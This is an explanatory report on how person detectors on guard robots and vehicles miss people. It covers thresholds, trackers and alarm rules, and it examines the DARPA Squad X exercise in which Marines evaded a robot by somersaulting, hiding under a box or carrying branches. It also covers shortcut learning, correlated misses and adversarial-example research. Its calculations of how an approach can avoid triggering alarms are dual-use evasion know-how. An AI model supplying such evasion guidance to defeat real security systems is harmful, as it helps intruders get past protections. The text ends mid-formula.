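# How people can approach a person-detecting robot unnoticed: the evidence on detector blind spots

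## How a robot decides that a person is there

A person detector is software that marks where people appear in a sensor image and gives each mark a confidence score. Guard robots, self-driving cars and some factory machines use one to decide whether to raise an alarm, brake or carry on. Most person detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. These detectors find ordinary pedestrians well but do worse with people who look or move unlike those in the training images. A person can exploit this weakness, as Marines did when they approached a robot undetected in a field exercise.

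### From sensor to alarm

To decide whether a person is there, a guard robot first records the scene, and what it records depends on its type of sensor. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) compares the cameras that protected sites use. An ordinary camera measures visible light, so it needs a lit scene, and fog, rain or snow shortens its range. A near-infrared camera has its own lamp and works in the dark, but raindrops show up as thick stripes and insects gather in front of it. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that every object gives off, so it needs no light, but a person fades from view when the background is almost the same temperature.

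Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, along with the strength of the reflection. The lidar on an orchard robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) scanned in only 16 horizontal layers, two degrees apart. At ten metres the layers are about 35 centimetres apart, so a standing adult reflects roughly five of them and someone lying flat reflects one or none. Radar uses radio waves instead of light. It measures distance and how fast an object approaches or recedes, but it gives a much coarser outline. These instruments all measure light, heat, distance or speed, and software has to infer from those measurements whether a person is there.

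The detector proposes candidate boxes on the image, each with a score between 0 and 1. Several boxes usually cover the same person. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to filter them: a merging step reduces overlapping boxes, and then a confidence threshold removes every box whose score is too low. Suppose a man's three boxes score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.35. Merging keeps only the 0.81 box, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If he were crawling, his best box might score only 0.3, and the threshold would remove it before the later steps could use it.

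A tracker then links the detections in successive images into one moving object. Designers often add rules at this point to suppress momentary errors. One system that Lohani and colleagues review raises an alarm only after it has tracked an intruder for at least three images, and another waits for two seconds of movement towards the target. Some systems also discard objects that are smaller than expected for their position in the scene, which could remove a crouching person if the installer based the expected size on a standing one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a drawback of confirmation rules for a detector of signs. If the detector finds the sign in too few images, the system treats the sign as not detected.

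If the man passes all these steps, the robot sends an alarm. In the camera systems that Lohani and colleagues describe, a human operator receives a short clip and judges whether the intrusion is real. The operator can correct a false alarm but gets no clip of a person the software missed.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. A false alarm is a detection where there is no person. In tests on single images, a detection normally counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew. Many misses involve occlusion, where something hides part or all of a person. Feifel and colleagues distinguish occlusion by objects, such as cars and vegetation, from occlusion by other people in a crowd.

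The following counts are invented to show how the quantities vary together when an engineer changes only the threshold of one detector.

| Confidence threshold | People present | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 96 | 4 | 40 | 96% | 4% |
| Middle | 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| High | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 70% | 30% |

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025), a paper on a camera that identifies clothing by the light it reflects, describes the same trade-off for neural-network detectors in general. A lower threshold reduces misses but lets in more false alarms. How much a given threshold increases misses varies greatly between detectors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on street images containing 194,909 pedestrians. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose object detector, missed 5.5% of the pedestrians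 with no threshold, 18.9% at a threshold of 0.25, 27.5% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.75. Over the same range, the miss rate of a version of Cascade R-CNN trained for pedestrians rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The low miss rates with no threshold are not a realistic target, since the study does not report how many false alarms came with them.

Feifel and colleagues measured how many false detections come with a lower threshold. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors and picked out 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres of the car, roughly the distance that automatic emergency braking needs at 30 km/h. For each detector, they then found the threshold that missed the fewest of these people. At that threshold, even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 "ghost" detections per image, meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one of the 348 pedestrians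 at a threshold of 0.01, which lets almost every box through.

People choose the detection threshold, and false alarms lead them to set it higher. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) reports rejecting a threshold of 0.2 for its camera service because of false alarms and getting the best results at 0.6. Lohani and colleagues report that installers of perimeter systems usually tune the thresholds by hand on site.

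The right setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. The UK Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) made this explicit in a scoring formula for security software. (The guide is now a historical document: the Home Office stopped distributing the test videos in 2014, according to its web page for the *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*.) The formula combines recall, r, with precision, p, the share of alarms that are genuine:

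F = (α + 1)rp / (r + αp)

The weight α sets how much recall counts. For detecting people in a fenced zone, the Home Office used 0.65 where a guard must respond to each alarm at once, and 75 where the alarm only starts a recording for later review. For the invented detector above, the live-alert score is 0.79 at the low threshold, 0.93 at the middle one and 0.85 at the high one. The recording scores are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.70. The same software should therefore run at the middle threshold for live alerts and at the low threshold for recording. Lohani and colleagues call missed intrusions a major failure for a perimeter system, but they also cite a system whose designers chose a high threshold because the live-alert score favoured precision.

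### Why no detection does not mean nobody is there

*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) points out that most object detectors in use work from a fixed list of categories, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Training teaches the network to put boxes on objects in those categories and to treat everything else as background. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector can either give an object from outside the list the label of a listed category or ignore it. A person who does not resemble the people in the training images can also be mislabelled or ignored.

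Ono laid clothes on the ground in irregular shapes and ran the YOLOv5 family of detectors on images of them. The detectors often gave the clothes labels such as "dog" or "kite". The test kept only boxes labelled "person", so it discarded these detections. This shows how a system can locate something, mislabel it and then report nothing, but it is weak evidence of how often YOLOv5 misses a fallen person, because the clothes were empty.

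*NEST* (2026) describes another way a detector can miss an object. One modified detector drew boxes around 61% of the objects from categories absent from its training, but then left them out of its final list of detections because patches of background scored higher. This finding concerns unfamiliar kinds of object, not people in unfamiliar postures, and other detectors may behave differently.

A detector's output can therefore be empty either because the yard is empty or because the box around a man in it scored only 0.3. A good recall figure does not settle which, because recall describes only the people in the test images. If hardly any of them crawl, a detector with 90% recall could still miss nearly everyone who does. A carefully chosen threshold also does not carry over to new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies that tuned thresholds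 on familiar data and then tested under distribution shift, where the data in use differs from the training data. In one of them the detector's errors were mostly misses, and neither study could guarantee a miss rate in the changed conditions.

### Guard robots and safety stops

How much the background default matters depends on the machine's job. A guard robot of the kind described so far raises an alarm when it recognises a person, so someone approaching under a cardboard box sets off no alarm if the detector does not recognise them. A safety system has a simpler task. It can halt a vehicle or a robot arm whenever anything occupies the space ahead, so it stops for a box whether or not a person is inside.

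A guard robot can't simply raise an alarm for everything, because too many harmless things move around a protected site. The Home Office's list of distractions for its fenced zone includes foxes, rabbits, birds, bags, insects on the camera and shadows through the fence. An unnecessary stop delays a slow machine by a few seconds, but an unnecessary alarm takes up a guard's attention, and guards who get too many will start to ignore them. The problem is harder still for a car in traffic, because braking at speed for something that isn't there is disruptive and can be dangerous.

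Lohani and colleagues nevertheless argue that the guard should work more like the safety stop. They define an intrusion as an unauthorised type of object moving in a protected area at a prohibited time, and note that nobody can write a complete list of unauthorised objects. It is easier to list what may enter, such as small animals, and treat everything else that moves as a possible intruder. This is close to presence detection, which senses that something is there or moving without deciding what it is.

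One device can also combine the two approaches. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) describes a prototype for robots that work alongside people. The sensor registers a person when it finds either a warm body with a roughly human shape or movement between successive thermal images. Someone whose unusual posture fails the shape test can still trigger the sensor by moving, but it might miss someone who holds such a posture and stays still.

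If a robot has separate guard and safety functions, they can respond differently to the same object. A patrol robot may stop in front of a person hidden in a cardboard box, wait for the obstacle to clear and alert no one. The safety function has then detected an obstacle, but the guard function has missed the person, so a claim that someone approached a robot "undetected" needs to specify which function failed.

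### Blind spots, chance misses and hidden areas

In this report, a blind spot is a kind of appearance, posture, movement or condition in which a detector systematically misses people even though the sensor records them. A driver's blind spot, an area the driver cannot see, is a different problem. If a person is behind a wall, outside the camera's field of view or between two lidar layers, the sensor has no data about them, so improving the detector will not help. Someone has to move the sensor or add another.

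Some misses happen by chance. Lohani and colleagues tested a perimeter system built on YOLOv2, an older object detector, and found that it often lost an intruder from one image to the next and then found the same person again. Trackers cope well with such errors. Suppose an alarm requires a detection in at least three of five images. If the detector misses a walking man in one image out of ten, at random, the chance that he triggers no alarm is below 1%. That figure is too low for real systems, because successive images look alike and so misses are not fully independent. The rule still makes the system reliable for the walking man, but it makes the system almost useless against a rolling man whom the detector finds in only one image out of ten, since the chance that he triggers no alarm is above 99%.

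The same test revealed an apparent blind spot. The Home Office's videos include intruders who crawl, drag themselves along the ground or roll towards a fence. Lohani and colleagues inspected the intrusions that the YOLOv2 system had failed to detect within one or two seconds and found people moving in these ways. The system detected them when they eventually stood up. The researchers attribute the failures to the training images, which they say showed only standing people. The system's false alarms came from an upright signboard, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the researchers only inspected the failures visually and did not run a controlled comparison, and intruders far from the camera were also harder to detect. To distinguish a blind spot from the effects of chance or distance, a tester would need to film the same people at the same distances, upright and on the ground,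 and compare the miss rates over many repetitions.

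## The field exercise in which Marines approached a robot undetected

The best-known case of people getting past a person detector comes from a US military exercise. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard about it from Phil Root, an Army officer who managed the Squad X programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to DARPA's *Squad X* page, the programme aimed to give infantry squads robots and sensors that detect threats at the pace of a squad on foot. Part of the task was to recognise people approaching the squad in a built-up area.

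### What the Marines did

According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, they played a game against it. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected would win. Eight tried, and Root told Scharre that the system detected none of them.

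*Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot*, in PC Gamer, has the longest extract from the book in the press, in which Root describes what five of the eight Marines did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. One carried fir tree branches in front of him, with little but his smile showing. Each tactic changed a different aspect of what a camera would record.

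| Tactic | Marines | Body shape | Movement | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somersaulting | 2 | Curled up, low and constantly turning | Rolling | Whole body in view |
| Cardboard box | 2 | Replaced by the outline of a box | That of a box shifting along the ground | Little or nothing of either man |
| Fir branches | 1 | Upright, with the outline broken up | Walking | Part of the face |

The somersaults are the clearest example of a blind spot, because the men were uncovered and in full view of the camera. The box hid two men almost completely, so a detector could have found them only by treating a moving box as suspicious. The man with the branches kept the upright walk that the system had been exposed to for six days, so unfamiliar movement is a poor explanation for his success. Hiding his outline seems to have been enough. One game cannot separate the effects of posture and covering.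 That would require controlled experiments that vary them one at a time.

Task & Purpose also mentions Marines "standing behind a tree". A tree trunk would hide a Marine from the sensor, so his success would not reveal a blind spot in the detector. In the extract that PC Gamer reprints, however, the Marine carries the tree with him as he moves.

### Root's and Scharre's explanations

Scharre explains that the engineers had trained the system to detect people walking, and the Marines did something else. He calls this distributional shift, his term for distribution shift. Root told Scharre that people are hard to recognise because their appearance varies. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, he said, but a person walking looks different from a person standing, and carrying a weapon changes their appearance again. Six days of walking would therefore cover only a small part of what a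 person can look like.

In an interview with Task & Purpose, Scharre called algorithms "brittle" and said that there will always be unusual cases they handle badly. He adds that an enemy makes this problem worse, since opponents look for such cases on purpose and keep changing what they do. The Marines found their tactics within a day and needed no knowledge of machine learning. Scharre also warned that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

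His explanation fits the somersaulting men well. Somersaulting 300 metres takes minutes, so the system must have made the same error repeatedly, as models do when their training data has a gap. Distance doesn't explain the error, since the men ended up close to the robot. The explanation is less complete for the box, because more footage of people in unusual postures would not have helped when only cardboard was visible.

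A confidence threshold set too high could also explain all eight misses, as could a prototype that was unreliable even with people who walked normally. Root doesn't say how the other three Marines approached. If one of them simply walked up to the robot, the system's problem went beyond unfamiliar postures and disguises.

### One witness and many retellings

Root was in a good position to know what happened. According to his official DARPA biography, *Dr. Phil Root*, he managed Squad X before becoming deputy director of another DARPA office in June 2019. He also had little reason to invent a failure in his own programme. But he was telling a funny story from memory, and people tend to retell the tests that went badly wrong. The game would probably not have reached the book if the robot had caught six of the eight Marines.

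DARPA has partly confirmed the story. A spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the book appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, the programme that developed sensors and software for Squad X. The spokesperson had not read the book and did not dispute the result. The spokesperson also said that the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations" in the next experiment, which took place in a much harder environment. DARPA gave no figures for either experiment.

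The date of the exercise is also missing. DARPA announced the programme's first contracts in December 2015, in *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015), and Root left for his new post in June 2019, so the exercise probably took place between those dates. The same announcement lists nine contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the software company Kitware. Nobody has said publicly which of them built the robot's detector or what kind of model it used. DARPA wanted the programme's systems to sense threats up to 1,000 metres away, so the Marines who somersaulted for 300 metres were well within the intended range.

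Many news outlets carried the story in January 2023, but they added little independent evidence. Most worked from a page of the book that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, had posted on Twitter. Task & Purpose added the interview with Scharre and Business Insider added the reply from DARPA, while the other outlets mainly introduced discrepancies.

Accounts differ most on what the Marines fooled. Root calls it a robot. The Task & Purpose headline calls it a security camera, although the article quotes Root's word. Scharre's institute, the Center for a New American Security, also called it a security camera when it reposted the opening of the article as Hauptman's *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* describes several cameras, says the US Army ran the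 test, and presents Scharre's explanation as a quotation from Root. Cryer's *Two marines fooled a military AI using a classic Metal Gear Solid technique* calls the machine a targeting system.

"Robot" is the safer description because Root used the word himself, and his account is the best evidence. The difference matters to anyone who buys security equipment, because the exercise tested a military prototype, not a commercial camera. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds to the confusion by describing a test of motion detection. Two men somersaulting towards a working motion detector should set it off, so their success makes sense only if the system was designed to detect people.

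Accounts also differ on whose idea the game was. According to Business Insider, the Marines devised it, whereas Root told Scharre that he wanted to see what would happen. It matters more whether the eight players came from the squad that had supplied the training data, as Futurism reports. If so, they had watched the engineers film nothing but walking for six days, and knew more about the system's likely gaps than a stranger would. Their success would then show what informed opponents can do, but would be weaker evidence of how an intruder would fare when encountering the robot for the first time.

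### What eight misses can establish

Suppose the system had the same chance, p, of detecting each Marine, and that the attempts were independent. The chance that it would miss all eight is

(1 − p)⁸

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.31, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any detection rate from zero to about 31%. But the two men under the box did not make separate attempts, and the two who somersaulted may have set off together. If each pair counts as one attempt, there were only six attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 39%.

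The results show almost nothing about how well any single tactic works. Two independent misses of somersaulting men are compatible with a detection rate of up to 78%, and the single miss of the man with the branches is compatible with a rate of up to 95%. The game therefore gives no basis for ranking the tactics.

Even a count of six attempts may overstate the evidence, because all the Marines faced the same robot, running the same software at the same place on the same day. A bad threshold or a faulty sensor would have affected every approach, and eight misses with one shared cause provide little more evidence than a single miss.

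A detection rate of 31% would still be poor for a robot meant to notice people approaching. But we can't tell whether the tactics caused the misses without knowing how often the robot detected Marines who walked up normally, and neither Root nor DARPA has reported such a control run. If the prototype detected only 30% of people walking normally, it would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time.

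A control run would have taken little effort. Suppose eight more Marines had walked to the robot normally and it had detected all of them. If the tactics made no difference, the chance that all eight detections would be of walkers is 1 in 12,870. If it had detected only four walkers, the chance would be 1 in 26, which is much weaker evidence that the tactics worked. The false-alarm rate and the detection threshold also matter, but DARPA has published neither.

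The exercise is much better evidence for the modest claim that people with no special equipment can get past a military person detector, since one example is enough to show this. If Root's account is accurate, the Marines got past at least one, which engineers had trained on footage of people walking. The exercise doesn't show how common such failures are or whether current detectors share them.

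### What DARPA published about Squad X

DARPA published reports on later Squad X experiments, but they contain no detection rates. *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes a week of tests at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert. Marines used robots with sensors to find enemy positions and could fire on them before the enemy noticed any movement. DARPA called the tests a success, but it did not report how many enemy positions the robots missed or whether anyone playing the enemy tried to fool the robots.

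In the next tests at the base, in early 2019, the squads moved through open desert and mock city blocks. According to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), ground and air robots scouted ahead and watched the squad's flanks with cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance tools, some of them simulated. This is close to the task the prototype had failed. The report describes how the squads' tactics evolved and mentions requests for an easy-to-learn user interface, but again gives no data on misses or false alarms. Either of these tests might be the one that "exceeded expectations", but DARPA has not said which it was.

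In Stone's *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, an article on the Twentynine Palms work, Root described the detection software in more detail. The team had trained the ground system to concentrate on doors and windows so that it would find people as soon as they came out. The system also combined infrared scans with motion data and still images, and showed the operator each piece of evidence behind a warning. Motion data could in principle reveal a somersaulting man missed by a detector that looks for walking people. Concentrating on doors and windows would help much less against someone crossing an open traffic circle. Root did not say whether the team repeated the Marines' game with this version.

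### Later tests with adversarial teams

In 2025 DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme that turns this kind of game into a formal test. It is building a red team, a group permitted to attack a system as an enemy would. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives as the reason that most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, makes the stronger claim that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. This is compatible with Root's story, because the Marines beat an early prototype in a game, and the page is mainly about technical attacks such as tampering with training data or computing a pattern that misleads the model.

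*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes planned tests that include the comparison the Squad X game lacked. Testers measure a system's performance without interference, B, and under attack, N. The ratio P = N/B is the share of performance that remains under attack. For example, a self-driving ground vehicle that averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack has a P of 0.6. In the Marines' game, N was 0 out of 8 and B is unknown.

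The red team's effectiveness, R, also depends on the time T and the cost C of preparing the attack, both put on a normalised scale:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

The weights θ add up to one and set the importance of each term. With equal weights, P = 0.6 and T = C = 0.3, R is 2.5. A cheap attack that takes little time scores higher than an expensive one that does the same damage, so a cardboard box would score very high if it worked. SABER plans four experiments on ground vehicles over nine months, followed by four on drones. The first ground-vehicle experiment is the baseline.

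A prospective bidder asked whether it would be enough for the red team to defeat only the camera on a vehicle that also has lidar. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian argued that testers had concentrated too much on the model and should also examine the sensors, data links and surroundings.

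DARPA's public material on SABER describes plans but gives no results. Any results would also be only indirect evidence about person detection, because the main measures are a vehicle's average speed and a drone's rate of completed missions. A red team could slow a vehicle considerably without hiding anyone from it.

The US Army is training its target-recognition software for drones on images from a range of environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. It has announced no detection rates, and feedback from soldiers who use the software doesn't show how well it detects people trying to evade it.

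## Why training on typical people leaves gaps, and what changes when someone looks for them

Research on how detectors learn gives a general reason to expect failures like the robot's in the Marines' game, though the game alone can't show why the robot failed. How much such failures matter depends on whether people look or move unusually by accident or to avoid detection.

### What a detector learns from its examples

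Distribution shift, which Scharre blamed for the robot's failure, can arise even between two collections of photographs. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on one collection of images did badly on another, even though both used the same labels. Two collections can each contain thousands of examples labeled "person" and still differ in the kinds of people they show.

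A detector may give little warning that the images it is processing are unfamiliar. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares results on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and COCO-O, which shows similar objects in other styles. On pictures of tattoos, the accuracy score fell by about 76% for the detector Faster R-CNN and about 69% for RT-DETRx. Tattoos are an extreme case, but the measured uncertainty of RT-DETRx and another detector, YOLOv8x, rose only slightly as their performance fell sharply.

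Detectors also miss people in familiar photographs without giving any warning. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) started with a detector that found 64.3% of the people in COCO images. They added a monitor that rejects images on which it predicts a miss. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, but someone still has to deal with the rejected ones.

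Much of what is unfamiliar to a detector consists of situations that are each rare, known together as the long tail. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes this problem for self-driving cars, which encounter a few kinds of event constantly and a great many others rarely. If a thousand situations each appear in one image out of 10,000, up to a tenth of all images show one of them, but a training set of 100,000 images contains only about ten examples of each.

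*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) shows how seldom some kinds of people and objects appear in driving data. Annotators spent eight months searching 423,798 images from 11 collections for 90 rare categories, including people on crutches, wheelchairs, firefighters and refuse collectors. Each of the 30 rarest categories appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,300. None of the 90 categories is for people who crawl or roll, so the study can't show how rare they are.

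A detector may fail to learn what a crawling man looks like because few training images show one. It may instead learn a shortcut, a cue that merely happens to accompany people in those images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. If nearly everyone in the training images stands upright, a tall, narrow outline is a good enough sign of a person, and nothing in training discourages the network from relying on it. The upright signboard that set off the YOLOv2 perimeter system fits this explanation.

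Networks also seem to rely more on cues that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and Fel, 2023) separated how reliably a cue predicts the right label from how easily a model can extract it. Linear models showed little bias towards easy cues, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one. A network can therefore rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one even when the training data contain both. More footage of people walking would not fix this, because the easy cue would still identify them.

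Detectors can also use backgrounds as shortcuts. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs, either pasted them onto new backgrounds or rotated them within the original scene, and ran five detectors on the results. New natural backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, although the objects looked the same. Rotation increased misses by 94% on average. The detectors returned fewer boxes but seldom mistook the altered object for something else.

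The researchers think that the networks often produced no candidate box at all, rather than one with a low score. If so, lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of the missing objects. The percentages don't carry over to people, because the background test used things such as vehicles, animals and furniture, and a digitally rotated cut-out doesn't bend as a rolling man does. But Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same dependence on background in unedited photographs, so editing alone doesn't explain it. Training on altered scenes improved results on both ordinary and altered images, but recovered only part of the loss.

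### How a good average hides a gap

Suppose that 98% of the people in a test set are upright and the detector finds 95% of them. The other 2% are crouching, and it finds 40% of those. (The figures here and in the next calculation are illustrative.) Overall recall is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.939

or about 94%. That is a fair forecast for a robot that meets upright and crouching people in the same proportions. An adversary who always crouches faces a recall of 40%.

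The average also gives developers little reason to close the gap. Raising recall for crouching people from 40% to 95% would add only 1.1 percentage points to overall recall. Developers could gain as much by improving recall for upright people from 95% to just over 96%, using images that are far easier to collect.

Researchers call this pattern hidden stratification, meaning that a model does well overall but badly on a subset. The 2023 survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* notes that datasets often label only the broad class and that training usually optimises average performance. If images are labelled only "person", nobody can calculate the 40% without going back and marking who is crouching.

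The term comes from medical imaging, where the gaps can be very large. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a model that was right about 89% of the time for a group of men with a high body mass index but found only about 10% of the positive cases among them. Both figures can be true because few men in the group were positive. Accuracy is even less informative than recall here, since a model can score well just by labeling the negative cases correctly.

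*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, and warns that they need extensive knowledge of how people will use the system to identify those subsets. Identifying them is harder for developers of guard robots than for developers of pathology software, because intruders can invent new subsets, as the Marines did.

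A tester who thinks to test a posture also needs enough examples to measure recall on it. In the proportions above, a test set of 500 people includes ten who crouch. If the detector finds four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on crouching people runs from 12% to 74%.

### From one miss to a whole approach

A recall of 40% may sound encouraging to an intruder, but it applies to a single image, and a camera records many images during an approach. Take the rolling man from the earlier example, whom the detector misses in 90% of images. His approach lasts 200 images, or 20 seconds at ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector never finds him is

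0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 7 in 10 billion. If a single detection sets off the alarm, he has no realistic hope.

His prospects improve greatly under the earlier rule that an alarm needs at least three detections in five images. The chance that he triggers it in a single group of five is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Over 40 separate groups of five images, the chance of no alarm is (1 − 0.0086)⁴⁰, or about 71%. If the system checks the latest five images after every new one, it has more opportunities to catch him, and the chance of no alarm falls to about 44%. Requiring four detections in five raises that chance to about 98% over separate groups. The stricter rule would still seem to work well in tests with ordinary walkers, because a walker detected in 90% of images meets it in 92% of groups.

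An approach can therefore succeed only if the alarm rule is strict or the misses are correlated, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next more likely. Long approaches suggest correlation, because with independent misses the 71% chance of going unnoticed falls to about 3% over 2,000 images, a plausible number for a 300-metre somersault. This doesn't prove that the misses of the Marines' robot were correlated, since it may have had a stricter rule or a slower camera. But if its misses were independent, the rule would have to be much stricter or the camera much slower to explain them going unnoticed.

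In every row of the table below, the average miss rate is 90%, and only the clustering of the misses differs. In the middle row, the man alternates between spells averaging 90 images in which the detector always misses him and shorter spells in which it always finds him.

| How the misses occur | Chance of no detection in 200 images |
|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 7 in 10 billion |
| In runs averaging 90 images | About 10% |
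| In every image of an approach or in none | 90% |

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that misses at nearby moments are highly correlated because the same features of the object and its surroundings cause them. They gave each object in their tracker a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to persist. In one example, a detector lost a car for three time steps and found it again at the next, probably because the car was distant and black surfaces absorb lidar pulses. If a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance, the probability falls to 11% after the three misses. With the persistent state, it falls only to 87.5%.

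Motro and Ghosh tested their method on vehicles, where it improved tracking with three different detectors. *TRIM* (2026) adds indirect evidence from driving data. A monitor that reads a detector's internal activity could predict failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead, with only a modest loss of accuracy. However, the test didn't identify which object the detector had missed, so the monitor may have picked up difficult scenes rather than an object that the detector kept missing.

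A safety calculation can underestimate risk if it treats misses as independent when they share a lasting cause. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object after nine consecutive misses. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of missing the object in each image, the chance of missing it in all nine images of a given run would be about two in a trillion. But if a lasting cause makes the detector miss the object in every image, nine misses take less than a second at ten images a second. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) therefore simulates detection gaps with average lengths of up to ten seconds to study how a car behaves during them. An adversary can create a lasting cause deliberately by holding the same posture throughout the approach.

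### Gilmer's rules of the game

A detector's average performance can hide the cases where it fails, and an adversary can choose those cases. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes how much choice an adversary has by treating an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted inputs, and by the order in which the two sides move.

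An attacker may want to cause one specific error, such as passing for a particular employee, or any error at all. The attacker may have full access to the model and its training data, no inside information, or something in between, and sometimes gets only a limited number of tries. The inputs an attacker may use also vary. In the strictest case, the attacker receives a random image and may make only changes that no human could detect. In the loosest, any input is allowed. In other cases, the attacker may have to keep the content recognisable, avoid arousing suspicion, or deliver a payload, just as disguised malware must still work. The order of play determines whether the attacker or the defender must commit first, and whether the loser can try again.

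The scheme fits the Marines' tactics, although it was not designed for people approaching robots. It also fits adversarial clothing, which is printed with a pattern that a computer has optimised to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present.

| | Cardboard box | Somersault | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error that prevents an alarm | Any error that prevents an alarm | Usually any error that hides the wearer |
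| Knowledge | None of the model, perhaps some of the training footage | None of the model, perhaps some of the training footage | Access to the model, to its answers or to a similar model |
| Permitted inputs | Anything that delivers a man to the robot | Anything that delivers a man to the robot | Anything wearable, or only ordinary-looking clothes if guards are watching |
| Order of play | After the engineers trained the detector | After the engineers trained the detector | After the defender has chosen a detector |

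The box and the somersault have identical entries, although the box hides the man and the somersault leaves him in full view. The scheme classifies what an attacker is free to do, not why the detector fails, so it can't replace the distinction between a hidden person and a blind spot.

Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves second has a significant advantage, because he can collect examples of the attack and train on them. DARPA's engineers could have filmed somersaults and retrained their detector, though the Marines could then have tried something else. A pattern computed from the defender's own model is harder to defend against, because the attacker can compute a new one whenever the defender retrains, so there is no fixed set of examples to learn.

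### The dispute over tiny image changes

Gilmer and colleagues used their scheme to criticise research on defences against adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. In well over fifty papers they found essentially the same game. The attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y and may add a change δ, as long as its size stays below a small limit ε. The attacker then looks for the change that makes the model's error, L, as large as possible:

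δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

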